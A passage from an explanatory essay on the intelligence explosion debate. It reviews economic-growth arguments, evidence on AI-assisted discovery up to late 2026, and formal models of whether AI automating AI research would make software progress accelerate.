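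This means the theorem is not a valid objection to AI. The octopus objection fails too, because people have learned to drive cars and fly aeroplanes, and could presumably learn to control a robot with eight arms. On children, Yudkowsky argues that other people were always present as humans evolved, so there was no selection pressure for brains that develop without them. An engineer might still be able to build a mind that does. He also points to AlphaGo Zero, which reached a superhuman level at Go in three days by playing against itself, without studying the human games that its predecessor had learned from.

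Go is unusually suited to this kind of learning because it has fixed rules and an indisputable winner. Chollet makes a stronger point when he says that individual brains are the wrong thing to measure, since people owe most of their abilities to tools, books and each other. Yudkowsky replies that, from the outside, it matters little whether a system is one agent or a hundred, as long as it pursues its goals coherently.

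Chollet's point can also support the case for rapid change. If large groups achieve more than brilliant individuals, AI could have a great effect by supplying a very large number of competent researchers. Twice as many computers can run twice as many copies, even if doubling the computing power of a single system would make it only slightly more intelligent. The reader of *Summary* who defended the possibility of accelerating research also argued that having orders of magnitude more intellectual labour from AI than from people would matter a great deal, even if no single machine were orders of magnitude more intelligent. Copies may duplicate each other's work or compete for the same computers, so a million of them won't necessarily do a million times as much research. But Thorstad's objections to a thousandfold rise in intelligence don't apply to a thousandfold rise in the number of researchers.

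Chollet's 2017 description of AI systems as "hyper specialized in extremely narrow tasks", such as playing Go or classifying images, is out of date. A single system can now write software, translate, analyse images and answer questions in most academic fields. Chollet's position has also changed. In January 2025, in remarks that Willison quotes, he said that a system able to pass ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles he had designed, showed "non-zero fluid intelligence" and was doing more than repeating memorised skills. He added that this revealed little about how close such a system was to human intelligence.

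### Thorstad on Chalmers and Bostrom

Thorstad argues that the two best-known philosophical defences of an explosion are too weak to overcome these doubts. Chalmers's main evidence that design ability keeps pace with intelligence was the difference between Turing and an average person. Thorstad objects that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful, so it provides no evidence that returns would not diminish over many generations. He also objects that Chalmers confuses intelligence with the ability to design machines, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer.

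Thorstad thinks that most of Bostrom's reasons for expecting easy progress near human level describe real but limited gains. Better brain emulations, more training data and more hardware would all help, but Bostrom gives no reason to think they would lead to superintelligence. Humanity already has access to all the books in the Library of Congress, for instance. He regards Bostrom's other suggestions, a single decisive insight or a sudden shift to general reasoning, as restatements of the hope for an explosion rather than evidence that one will happen.

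Thorstad's most specific criticism is that Bostrom's equation for singular growth assumed roughly constant effort, when the effort put into improving chips had been rising steeply. Thorstad infers that recalcitrance has been rising too, in which case Bostrom's model would not even produce exponential growth.

The correction to the history is right, but the inference from it is incomplete. The effort needed to double chip density rose 18-fold, but each doubling ended up adding about three million times as many transistors, so the effort per additional transistor fell about 165,000-fold. If research ability were proportional to chip density, the Bloom figures would lower p in Bostrom's model from 2 to about 1.8, and intelligence in the model would still become infinite in finite time.

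Thorstad's conclusion therefore depends on his claim that intelligence rises much more slowly than hardware. By the same figures, hardware would improve roughly exponentially if 32 times the hardware only doubled a system's research output, and more slowly if output less than doubled. Neither Thorstad nor Bostrom measured how research output depends on hardware.

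## 2020 to 2026: Whether more capable machines would transform the world

Thorstad and other sceptics mostly doubt that machines can become vastly more capable. Even if they can, the world might change slowly, so the premise also needs assumption 7, that more capable machines would quickly change the world. Since 2020, much of the argument for this assumption has come from economic history. Economic growth has sped up enormously before, probably because more people had more ideas, and AI could do the work of many more people.

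### Ten thousand years of growth

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer studied population estimates going back a million years, and in 2000 Hanson looked at economic output over a similarly long period. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), Roodman continued this work by fitting a curve to gross world product (GWP, the value of everything the world produces in a year) from 10,000 BCE to 2019. GWP rose from $1.6 billion to about $74 trillion over that time, in 1990 dollars. The last doubling took 19 years, while the early ones must have taken millennia.

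An exponential curve fits these figures badly. A hyperbolic curve fits them much better, but it goes to infinity in about 2047, give or take 16 years. Roodman then added random shocks to represent plagues, wars and lucky inventions, and simulated thousands of alternative histories. When the model starts from 2019, the chance that output never reaches infinity is 1 in 10^69. That probability holds only if the equation is right, so it is not evidence for the equation. When the same model starts from 10,000 BCE, the median date for infinite output is 1527.

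Roodman doesn't expect infinite output either, but he argues that the curve has a basis in standard economics. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, education and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, people reinvest enough to double all four. Doubling the first three doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output quadruples. People now have four times as much to reinvest, so each input rises from 2 to 6 and output rises ninefold, to 36. In the next generation, output rises 49-fold. If technology stayed the same, output would only double each time.

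The fit of Roodman's model has two weaknesses. The output figures before 1800 are largely guesses about population multiplied by a subsistence income of about $400 a head. The model also predicts poorly in the period with the best data. When Roodman fitted it only to earlier years, actual output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 exceeded 90% of the simulations. Since 1990, growth has been slower than the model predicts. This pattern looks more like Hanson's separate jumps than one smooth acceleration.

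In the richest countries, income per person has grown at a roughly constant rate for 150 years. Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) offers an explanation for both this and the earlier acceleration. For most of history, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas, which raised output again. Then people in rich countries began to have smaller families, and extra output stopped producing extra people. Davidson's *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* points out that models in which ideas get harder to find do not predict faster growth after 1880, because growth in these models can't accelerate without an accelerating population.

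History therefore gives good reason to think that growth rates can change greatly, and some reason to think that feedback between output and ideas can change them. It can't show that AI will restore that feedback, and the date of 2047 deserves little weight because the curve extrapolates from feedback that has already stopped working. The 1960 forecast of infinite population had the same form, and its jokingly chosen date, Friday 13 November 2026, has now passed.

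### Workers that people can build

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, argue that AI would restore the feedback loop between output and labor. A company can spend its profits on more machines, but it can't increase the number of people available to work. If AI could do people's jobs, companies could use their profits to buy more AI workers, which would produce more output.

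They call growth explosive if GWP in some year is at least 30% above its highest level in any earlier year. This is about ten times the usual rate, and the definition excludes a recovery from a crash. At 30% a year, the economy doubles every 2.6 years. Their main model is

Y = A × K^β

Y is output, A is productivity, and K is the stock of everything people can build, which now includes AI workers. If β is 1, doubling the factories and the AI workers doubles output. Productivity also rises, because part of the output pays for research. Erdil and Besiroglu use the Bloom study's figures for the US economy to put the exponent for research at 0.32, so doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by about 25%. Doubling the factories, the AI workers and the research effort therefore multiplies output by about 2.5. Growth is super-exponential whenever β is above 0.68, because β and 0.32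 then add up to more than 1.

An exponent of 0.32 would be far too low for research to speed itself up on its own. The feedback loop works because economic output also funds more machines and AI workers. Diminishing returns in research therefore weaken the economic argument less than they do Good's argument about machines designing machines, but the economic argument requires AI that can replace most workers, including manual workers.

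Erdil and Besiroglu also consider an economy with no technological progress. If software needed 10^15 operations per second to match a human brain, the computing for one AI worker would have cost about $15,000 at 2023 prices. An economy that saved a fifth of its income could then grow by 30% a year by adding workers and equipment. But their source's high estimate is 10^16 operations per second, which would raise the cost to $150,000 and make explosive growth unlikely at those prices. The calculation also leaves out the cost of robot bodies, and an industrial robot for a job such as spot welding costs about $100,000.

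They examine nine objections and think each one more likely than not to fail. They give the following four a 10% to 33% chance of preventing explosive growth:

- Governments might restrict the training of AI or keep it out of some jobs. Erdil and Besiroglu expect such controls to leak, as Britain's did when it tried to stop textile machinery and skilled workers from leaving the country between the 1780s and the 1840s.
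- Land, energy or some other input might run short. They estimate that energy use could grow about a thousandfold and built-up land more than sixtyfold, which leaves room for well over a decade of growth at 30%.
- Automation might be slow. A 10,000-fold rise in output spread over 80 years is growth of only 12% a year. Over 35 years it would be 30%.
- AI might be too unreliable to use without human supervision, which would leave people doing many essential tasks.

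A fifth objection, that official statistics would fail to record the growth, has the same rating but concerns measurement rather than the economy. If the four obstacles were independent and each had a 20% chance of stopping explosive growth, there would be a 59% chance that at least one would stop it. Erdil and Besiroglu think the true chance is lower, because an AI workforce that could get around one obstacle could probably get around others. They conclude that if AI that can do most human work arrives, explosive growth this century is about as likely as not.

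### The slowest essential task

The economist Samuel Hammond expects AI to speed up science and the economy, but not to bring sustained growth of 30% a year. His *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023), a reply to Erdil and Besiroglu, focuses on their assumptions about returns to scale. In models like theirs, a small change in the exponents can turn fading growth into growth that goes to infinity. The exponent for research comes from an economy where people do the research, and Hammond expects it to fall towards zero without a major technological breakthrough.

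If it did fall to zero, growth would be super-exponential only if β were above 1, so this is a strong objection to the main model. The objection is weaker against the calculation without technological progress, which needs no new ideas but does need output to double when machines and workers double together. Hammond also doubts that output would double, citing Qatar, where a nearly unlimited supply of migrant workers has made each extra worker worth very little. But Qatar can import labourers much faster than it can build everything else, whereas Erdil and Besiroglu assume that buildings and equipment grow in step with the workforce.

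Returns may also look better in one firm than in the whole economy. A pizzeria might get more efficient as it grows, until its customers get tired of pizza and want hamburgers. Ideas for making better pizza may not help with hamburgers. This is a good reason to expect research in one industry to help other industries less than its own, but not to expect growth to stop, since the customers are still spending their money.

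Hammond's most important point is that as machines make some things cheaper, spending shifts towards whatever still needs people. Televisions have become cheap, for example, while health care and child care have become expensive. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Hammond quotes the economist Charles Jones's summary that growth depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

Suppose an economy has ten essential tasks, each done by a tenth of the workers, and AI takes over nine of them at almost no cost. If all the workers move to the tenth task, they can do ten times as much of it, so output rises tenfold. After that, the economy can grow only as fast as the tenth task improves. The table shows the multiple by which output could rise under a formula that Erdil and Besiroglu use. The first column of results is the limiting case, in which doing more of one task can't make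 up at all for doing less of another.

| Share of tasks AI cannot do | No substitution | Weak substitution | Moderate substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4 | 8 | 128 |
| 10% | 10 | 32 | 3,200 |
| 5% | 20 | 89 | 36,000 |

These are upper limits, because they assume that AI labour is unlimited for every other task and that all workers can switch jobs. In 2023 Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the computing hardware in the world could run at most 100 million simulated workers. By their definition, an eightfold rise is explosive only if it takes less than eight years.

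The slowest essential task therefore limits how far output can rise, but the limit could be very high. Hammond is probably right that bottlenecks would eventually bring growth back to a normal rate. Whether explosive growth comes first depends on how many tasks AI can take over and how quickly, and neither side has a good way to estimate that.

### Decades of adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think more capable AI will transform the world slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on the pair's 2025 paper, Narayanan distinguishes between inventing a method, building products with it, and spreading those products through the economy. Each stage has its own speed limit. A language model can pass the bar exam, but lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions. Developers have to turn the model into a reliable product, workers have to learn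 to use it, and organisations then have to change how they operate.

Factories that switched to electricity had to go through this last stage, and self-driving cars took decades to develop because they had to learn from real roads. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better than them within five years. Forecasters now expect radiology to keep growing for decades, and Narayanan suggests this isn't because radiologists have some ability that AI lacks.

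By Narayanan's figures, about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. He estimates that this raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that AI made those hours about 25% more productive. Anthropic (2025) similarly found that 40% of US employees used AI at work, twice the share in 2023, whereas electricity took more than 30 years to spread from American cities to farm households. People have clearly been quick to try AI, but reorganising work around it is slow, and surveys of users hardly measure that.

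There is some evidence that economies have got better at putting new technologies to use. According to the International Monetary Fund (IMF, 2025), productivity gains from computing and communications were larger and came faster than the early gains from steam. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, adds that electricity produced no measurable gains for decades, so a delay doesn't show that a technology is unimportant. It also sets out the main argument for expecting faster adoption, which is that a sufficiently capable AI could learn on the job and solve the problems of its own deployment.

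Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison with older technologies is weakest on this last argument. A superintelligent AI could presumably redesign the factory around itself, which an electric motor could not do. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, AI need not resemble earlier technologies. But someone also has to pay for the new building, get permission for it and deal with the existing workforce, and the history of electrification is more relevant to those steps.

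### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI will probably fit a hundred years of technological progress into ten. To show how fast that would be, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in the decade after 1925. In that scenario, people land on the Moon in 1929 and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours.

In MacAskill and Moorhouse's calculation, human research effort grows by about 4% a year. The cost of running an AI model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, and the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5-fold. Together, these trends could multiply the number of AI systems doing research by 25 each year. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe this as 600 times faster than human growth, because a 25-fold increase is growth of 2,400%, which is 600 times 4%. Measured by how often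 each doubles, AI research effort would grow about 80 times faster than human research effort.

Once AI does as much research as people do, total research effort would grow at roughly the same rate as AI research effort. Allowing for ideas getting harder to find and researchers duplicating each other's work, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a century of progress in a decade would require research effort to grow about 600-fold, or nearly double every year. In their conservative scenario, training runs have stopped growing and AI doesn't speed up its own improvement, but AI research effort still grows fivefold a year. Over ten years it would grow about ten-million-fold, enough for more than 300 years of progress.

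The 600-fold requirement depends heavily on how much researchers duplicate each other's work. In the usual form of this model, if it took four times as many researchers to do twice as much research, effort would have to rise about 25,000-fold. That is still far below ten million, so the conclusion holds even if the assumption about duplication is far off.

Experiments are a more serious problem. MacAskill and Moorhouse round the requirement up to 1,000-fold and multiply it by ten to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, but they have no data to support the factor of ten. They expect AI to design far better experiments, reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. They also argue that progress is an average across fields, so medicine could make no progress while mathematics, computer science and computational biology advanced quickly enough to make up for it.

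Averaging progress across fields makes more sense for counting discoveries than for predicting how people will live, because a century of progress in mathematics would not make up for a lack of progress in medicine. Jones's point about essential tasks is a better guide for that prediction. The claim of a century of progress in a decade could therefore be true without the transformation most readers would imagine.

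MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect AI to solve the problem of controlling robots. Robots could then build factories, power plants and more robots, and industry could grow without more human workers. They expect this growth to start gradually because people would have to build the first generations of robots. Their argument repeats Erdil and Besiroglu's loop with the robot bodies included, and it depends on robotics, which is much less developed than AI that writes and reasons.

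### Discoveries and productivity by late 2026

If AI were already transforming research, the rate of discovery should be rising. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), by Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush, checks public records of security flaws, mathematical results and algorithms for such a rise. (METR is an organisation that measures what AI systems can do.) In August 2026, they found that the discovery of security flaws had accelerated sharply. The table gives the number of flaws disclosed in two widely used pieces of networking software, one browser and Microsoft's products.

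| Software | All of 2025 | 2026 to date | Of these, credited to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 (24 June) | 15 |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 (5 August) | 18 |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (4 August) | 37 |
| Microsoft | 1,243 | 1,927 (11 August) | 26 |

AI is credited with finding only a small share of the flaws in the two largest series, although some people may have used it without saying so. The number of serious flaws generally increased less than the number of minor ones. In the first half of 2026, the number of flaws that attackers are known to have used was only 10% higher than in the previous six months, while the number of disclosed flaws was 45% higher. Exploitation often comes months after disclosure, so the gap may narrow.

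METR judged in August that progress in mathematics had probably accelerated but was hard to measure. Monthly combinatorics submissions to the main preprint server roughly doubled, from 377 in January to 743 in July, but more papers do not necessarily mean more discoveries. Brand (2026) found in *Where is the acceleration of science?* that papers on the same server did not contain more theorems, figures or tables than before, and that mathematical papers had no fewer errors.

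Solutions to famous problems are better evidence, because mathematicians chose the problems long before AI could attempt them. By August, AI had helped solve three from the lists that METR tracks. One was the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a function built from polynomials can be reversed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Claude, the company's AI, found a counterexample to it in three or more dimensions. OpenAI's Astra constructed a non-sofic group, a kind of algebraic object that nobody had known to exist.

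In August, METR's lists still showed the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, as open. METR quotes an account of Anthropic's work on it, in which Jarred Sumner, an employee who isn't a mathematician, asked Claude to attempt the hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to the model. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Alpöge released a proof found with Claude in November. The proof is written in Lean, which lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). METR had called the solutions on its lists weak evidence of acceleration, and one more proof doesn't establish a trend.

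METR tracked seven measures of algorithmic progress and found no clear acceleration in any of them, although AI had contributed to two. The measures included the time needed to train a small language model, the speed of a commercial program that solves optimisation problems, and the strength of the chess engine Stockfish. Better software has added about 50 Elo points a year to Stockfish since 2013, and none of that gain has been credited to AI so far. Companies may be keeping their best algorithms secret, particularly those that speed up AI research, so an acceleration inside their laboratories might not appear in the public record.

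The wider economy shows little change so far. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), output per hour in US businesses outside farming grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020. But quarterly figures vary widely, and *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (Times of Oman, 2026) reported a first estimate of 3.6% for the same quarter. Productivity was 2.4% higher than a year earlier. It has grown by 2.3% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle and 2.2% since 1947. Manufacturing productivity fell slightly over the last year.

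AI may account for some of the improvement in productivity growth since the previous cycle, but growth is close to its post-war average. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast well. Erdil and Besiroglu would also expect this, since their argument is about AI that can replace most workers, which does not exist yet. The productivity figures are strong evidence only against the view that today's AI has already transformed the economy.

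### Work that a computer cannot check

The clearest successes have been on problems whose answers are easy to check. Lean can verify a proof regardless of its source, and a security researcher can test a flaw by trying to exploit it. An AI can therefore make thousands of attempts, discard the failures and learn from the rest. METR points out that answers are generally easy to check in the few fields where a single number measures progress, while physicists, chemists and biologists mostly rely on one another's judgement.

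Easy checking can't be the whole explanation, because algorithms are easy to check too. The first test shows whether a program is faster. METR suggests that spending may explain part of the difference, since companies have paid for enormous searches for security flaws, and that some problems may suit language models better. If so, success may not spread even to every other field where checking is easy. Some formal models of AI research distinguish narrow from broad capability for a similar reason.

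When answering a question requires an experiment, each attempt takes time and materials, though AI can help by choosing better experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, work that would have taken people millions of years by older methods. But AlphaFold learned from structures that biologists had measured in laboratories, and a predicted structure is an early step towards a drug, which must still be tested for safety. Narayanan similarly thinks medical research is limited mainly by missing knowledge rather than by a lack of computing power. Even an AI that reasoned perfectly from everything in print might be unable to predict how a new compound affects the liver.

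Construction is slow for a different reason. People often know how to build a power station or a chip factory, but producing and assembling the parts takes time. The fastest expansions on record give some idea of the limits. Erdil and Besiroglu note that China's economy grew by about 10% a year for long periods and by about 15% in its best years. Explosive growth would require the whole world economy to grow at twice that best rate. They think this is feasible with AI's help, and it might be, but better designs wouldn't make much difference until a great many robots had been built.

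Consent may be the hardest part to speed up. Some advances, such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, need nobody's permission, but a new reactor needs a licence and a clinical trial needs volunteers. More capable AI could prepare an application in an afternoon and make a better case for it, but officials, courts and neighbours would still take time to decide. Competition between countries might make them decide faster, since a country that approved new factories in weeks would put pressure on one that took years. Erdil and Besiroglu expect governments to find the economic and military advantages of AI too large to refuse. People could also let AI make some of these decisions, but they would have to consent to that too.

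## 2023 to 2026: Models of AI that does AI research

Unlike explosive growth in the whole economy, an explosion confined to AI research needs only AI that can replace AI researchers, who do nearly all their work on computers. Davidson published an early formal model of this process in 2023. Economists have since built simpler models, most of them designed to test whether better software could keep AI progress accelerating with a fixed supply of chips. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) explain that software matters most in the short run because a company can use an improved AI system for further research almost immediately. Better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction.

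### The standard model

Most of these models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe whole economies. In Ord's notation it is

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each one is. The exponent λ measures duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make progress only 1.4 times as fast, because some repeat each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find as efficiency rises. If β is 0, a fixed team raises efficiency by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, the team raises efficiency by the same amount every year, so the percentage growth falls.

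People alone therefore can't sustain exponential growth unless their numbers keep rising. Automation changes this by making the number of researchers depend on A. If AI can do all the research and a company has computing power C, then

L = CA

because doubling efficiency lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

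With C fixed, this is the familiar dA/dt = kA^p, with p = 1 + λ − β. Growth is singular when p is above 1, which happens when λ is greater than β. Most papers express this condition with the returns to research effort,

r = λ/β

Progress accelerates if r is above 1, continues exponentially if r is exactly 1, and slows if r is below 1. Ord uses r to mean p, not this ratio. Both have a threshold at 1 but are otherwise quite different. When λ is 1, an r of 1.2 corresponds to a p of 1.17, and p stays below 2 however large r gets.

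The returns r also apply when the researchers are human. Rearranging Jones's equation shows that A^β grows with the running total of L^λ, so if a field had always had twice as many researchers, its efficiency would now be about 2^r times as high.

The table assumes that λ is 1 and that the first doubling of efficiency takes six months.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Months for ten doublings (1,000-fold) | Months for twenty doublings (million-fold) | Months to infinity |
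|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 148 | 983 | Never |
| 1 | 1 | 60 | 120 | Never |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 38 | 50 | 55 |
| 1.9 | 0.72 | 21 | 21 | 21 |

Even at an r of 0.8, where growth slows over time, efficiency rises a thousandfold in about twelve years. The second doubling takes 5.3 months at an r of 1.2 and 7.1 months at 0.8, so these cases too would be hard to tell apart early on.

The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, and λ affects how quickly. If r is 1.2 but λ is only 0.5, the model takes 107 months to reach infinity instead of 55.

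Long before then, efficiency would hit some limit. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes that once AI has automated AI research, efficiency could still rise by a factor of between a million and ten thousand trillion. With r at 1.2 and λ at 1, the growth rate rises with the sixth root of efficiency, so progress would be only ten times faster than at the start at the lower limit, and about 460 times faster at the upper limit. Both figures assume that r stays constant until efficiency reaches the limit, but r would probably fall well before then.

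### Estimates of r

If efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, Jones's equation implies that r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The Bloom study's figures give an r of about 5 for computer chips and 0.2 for corn yields. AI research could fall almost anywhere between the two.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* traces the use of this ratio for AI software to a 2025 analysis by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson. They assumed that AI had already automated all AI research, then asked whether the AI workforce would grow faster than new ideas became harder to find. This reduces the question to a single number that researchers can try to estimate from past progress.

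The most widely used estimates come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, by Epoch AI authors Ho and Whitfill (2025), which covers computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). They measured research effort by counting the papers published in each field, and efficiency by using estimates of how quickly the computing needed for a given performance had fallen. Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, and the highest is for language models. The 90% range for language models is 1.07 to 3.21, but the ranges for the other two fields extend down to 0.73 and 0.38.

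Counting papers is a crude way to measure research. For example, language models use residual connections, a design that owes much to work in computer vision, but a count of language papers omits that work. The efficiency data are also crude, with only one average growth rate per field, so Ho and Whitfill had to assume steady progress, although they suspect that the arrival of reasoning models sped it up.

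They also estimated r without using papers. Between 2022 and 2025, OpenAI's spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while algorithmic efficiency roughly tripled each year. If computing counts for two-thirds of research effort and staff for one-third, total effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. This puts r at about 0.96, just below the threshold of 1. The true figure may be higher, because this method ignores academic research, which has probably grown more slowly. Their two methods are both reasonable but put r on opposite sides of 1, so the estimates don't establish whether progress would accelerate.

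Chan and colleagues use the estimates based on papers to calculate how fast an explosion might be. Averaging the three fields gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so r is about 1.4. If efficiency first doubles in 4.5 months, each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, and progress becomes ten times faster than today's after about 17 months.

A λ of 1.40 is hard to believe, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress. With the same r but a λ of 1, the tenfold speed-up takes 23 months, and with a λ of 0.5 it takes almost four years. The conclusion that progress would accelerate depends on r, but reaching the tenfold speed-up in as little as 17 months also requires researchers to get in each other's way very little.

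Chan and colleagues list several reasons why r might be wrong. Past software progress happened while computing power was growing rapidly, and some improvements, such as the transformer (the network design behind modern language models), work well only on large models. Some of the gains attributed to software may therefore have depended on more computing power, in which case r would be lower with a fixed supply of chips. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and including them would raise r. These estimates also measure how efficiently models are trained, whereas the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently it can use a model after training.

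Ho and Whitfill doubt that the equation applies at these speeds. Jones designed it for economies in which research and productivity grow by a few per cent a year. It sets no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, so it predicts that infinitely many researchers would make infinite progress in five minutes. Real research can't all be done at once, because some discoveries have to come before others.

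### Whether experiments limit research

In the standard model, labour is the only input to research, but AI companies also need computing power for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, try to measure how well labour can replace computing power. More careful researchers might design better experiments and so need fewer of them, or they might have more good ideas than they have the computing power to test.

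Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which describes how strongly firms switch from one input to another when relative prices change. If it is above 1, AI labour can make up for a lack of experiments, and an explosion is possible whenever r is above 1. If it is below 1, extra labour eventually adds almost nothing, and an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as research advanced. Whitfill and Wu think this is implausible because, if it were true, human researchers alone could have caused an explosion.

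If the elasticity is exactly 1, more labour always helps, but only in proportion to its share of research. Ho and Whitfill put that share at about a third, which divides every estimate of r by three. The range of 1.2 to 1.9 becomes 0.4 to 0.63, and progress slows in all three fields.

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for various years between 2014 and 2024. The price of computing fell sharply relative to researchers' pay, and the companies bought far more of it. When pay rose by 1% relative to the price of computing, they used about 2.6% more computing per employee. This elasticity of 2.58 suggests that computing and researchers can easily replace each other, so a shortage of computing need not stop an intelligence explosion.

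Whitfill and Wu then assumed that experiments are useful only if they grow in proportion to the largest models. They made one change, replacing each company's total computing with the number of such experiments it could afford. Although computing got cheaper, these experiments got more expensive because the largest models grew so quickly. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

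Better algorithms solve this problem if small experiments are good enough, because each experiment then needs less computing power. Doubling efficiency then gives the company twice as many researchers and twice as many experiments, and an explosion again requires only that r be above 1. But if experiments have to keep up with the largest model, better algorithms don't help, because they improve the largest model as well and each experiment still takes the same fraction of the company's computers.

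The data are too weak to choose between these cases, with only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments took 90% of research computing and final training runs only 10%. A wrong ratio would matter little if it stayed constant, but a changing one could distort both results. The near-zero elasticity is especially sensitive to this assumption, because a constant ratio implies that the number of large experiments each company could run never changed in ten years.

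Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already predict some features of large models from very small ones. AI might improve these predictions, which would make small experiments more useful. Ho and Whitfill suggest testing the limits directly by giving researchers randomly chosen amounts of computing and comparing their discoveries. This would be much more informative than another analysis of company accounts, but at the largest scale companies would have to give up a lot of valuable computing.

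An elasticity only slightly below 1 would still allow a large speed-up. Davidson's essay *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a formula with an elasticity of about 0.83, under which even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI would make software progress only about 30 times faster. At first, that would fit a year of progress into about twelve days, but the speed-up couldn't last indefinitely because ideas would get harder to find.

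### More researchers or better ones

Another weakness of the equation L = CA is that it treats research ability as a quantity that companies can add up. If that were right, some number of first-year computer science students could match Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Karthik Tadepalli rejects this assumption in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* and models two kinds of improvement separately. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing.

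An explosion then requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough that each one's version of r is above 1. If only efficiency improves, AI does more of the tasks it can already do, but the tasks left to people slow the research. If only capability improves, the same computers have to cover more tasks, so each task gets less computing.

In this model, AI never has to do every task, but the share left to people has to keep shrinking. With Tadepalli's figure for how well tasks replace each other, unlimited AI labour could raise research output to at most about 370 times what the same people could achieve alone if they still do 10% of the tasks. If they do 1%, the limit is about 134,000 times.

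Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for capability (95% range 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). When he drew values at random from the plausible ranges, 49% of the simulations produced an intelligence explosion. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of them. The result depends mostly on how fast efficiency has been improving, and existing estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. None of the simulations with the slowest fifth of rates produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

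The model leaves out any limit from experiments or training, so its 49% figure is not the probability of an explosion. The true probability would be much lower if experiments have to grow with the largest models. Tadepalli's more useful result is that abundant cheap labour and broad ability can't replace each other, so rapid progress in one is weak evidence that an explosion is coming.

### Multiplying around the loop

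Cunningham and colleagues offer a more general way to compare all these models. They draw each model as a diagram, with an arrow from every input to whatever it helps to produce. Each arrow has an elasticity, the percentage change in the output when the input rises by 1%. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities around it.

In their core loop, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. Suppose a 1% gain in efficiency raises capability by 0.5%, and a 1% gain in capability speeds up the discovery of algorithms by 0.8%. The loop then has a strength of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Existing algorithms also affect how easy it is to find new ones, and this second loop has a strength of 1 − β. If β is 0.5, the two strengths add up to 0.9. Progress accelerates only if the total is above 1, so here it slows.

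The standard model is a special case in which the core loop has a strength of λ, so the total is 1 − β + λ, which is p. In the diagram, a single weak arrow weakens the whole loop. For instance, if capability keeps rising but AI has to wait for experiments, the arrow from capability to discovery gets weaker. The elasticities can therefore fall over time, and a loop that is strong enough today may not stay that way.

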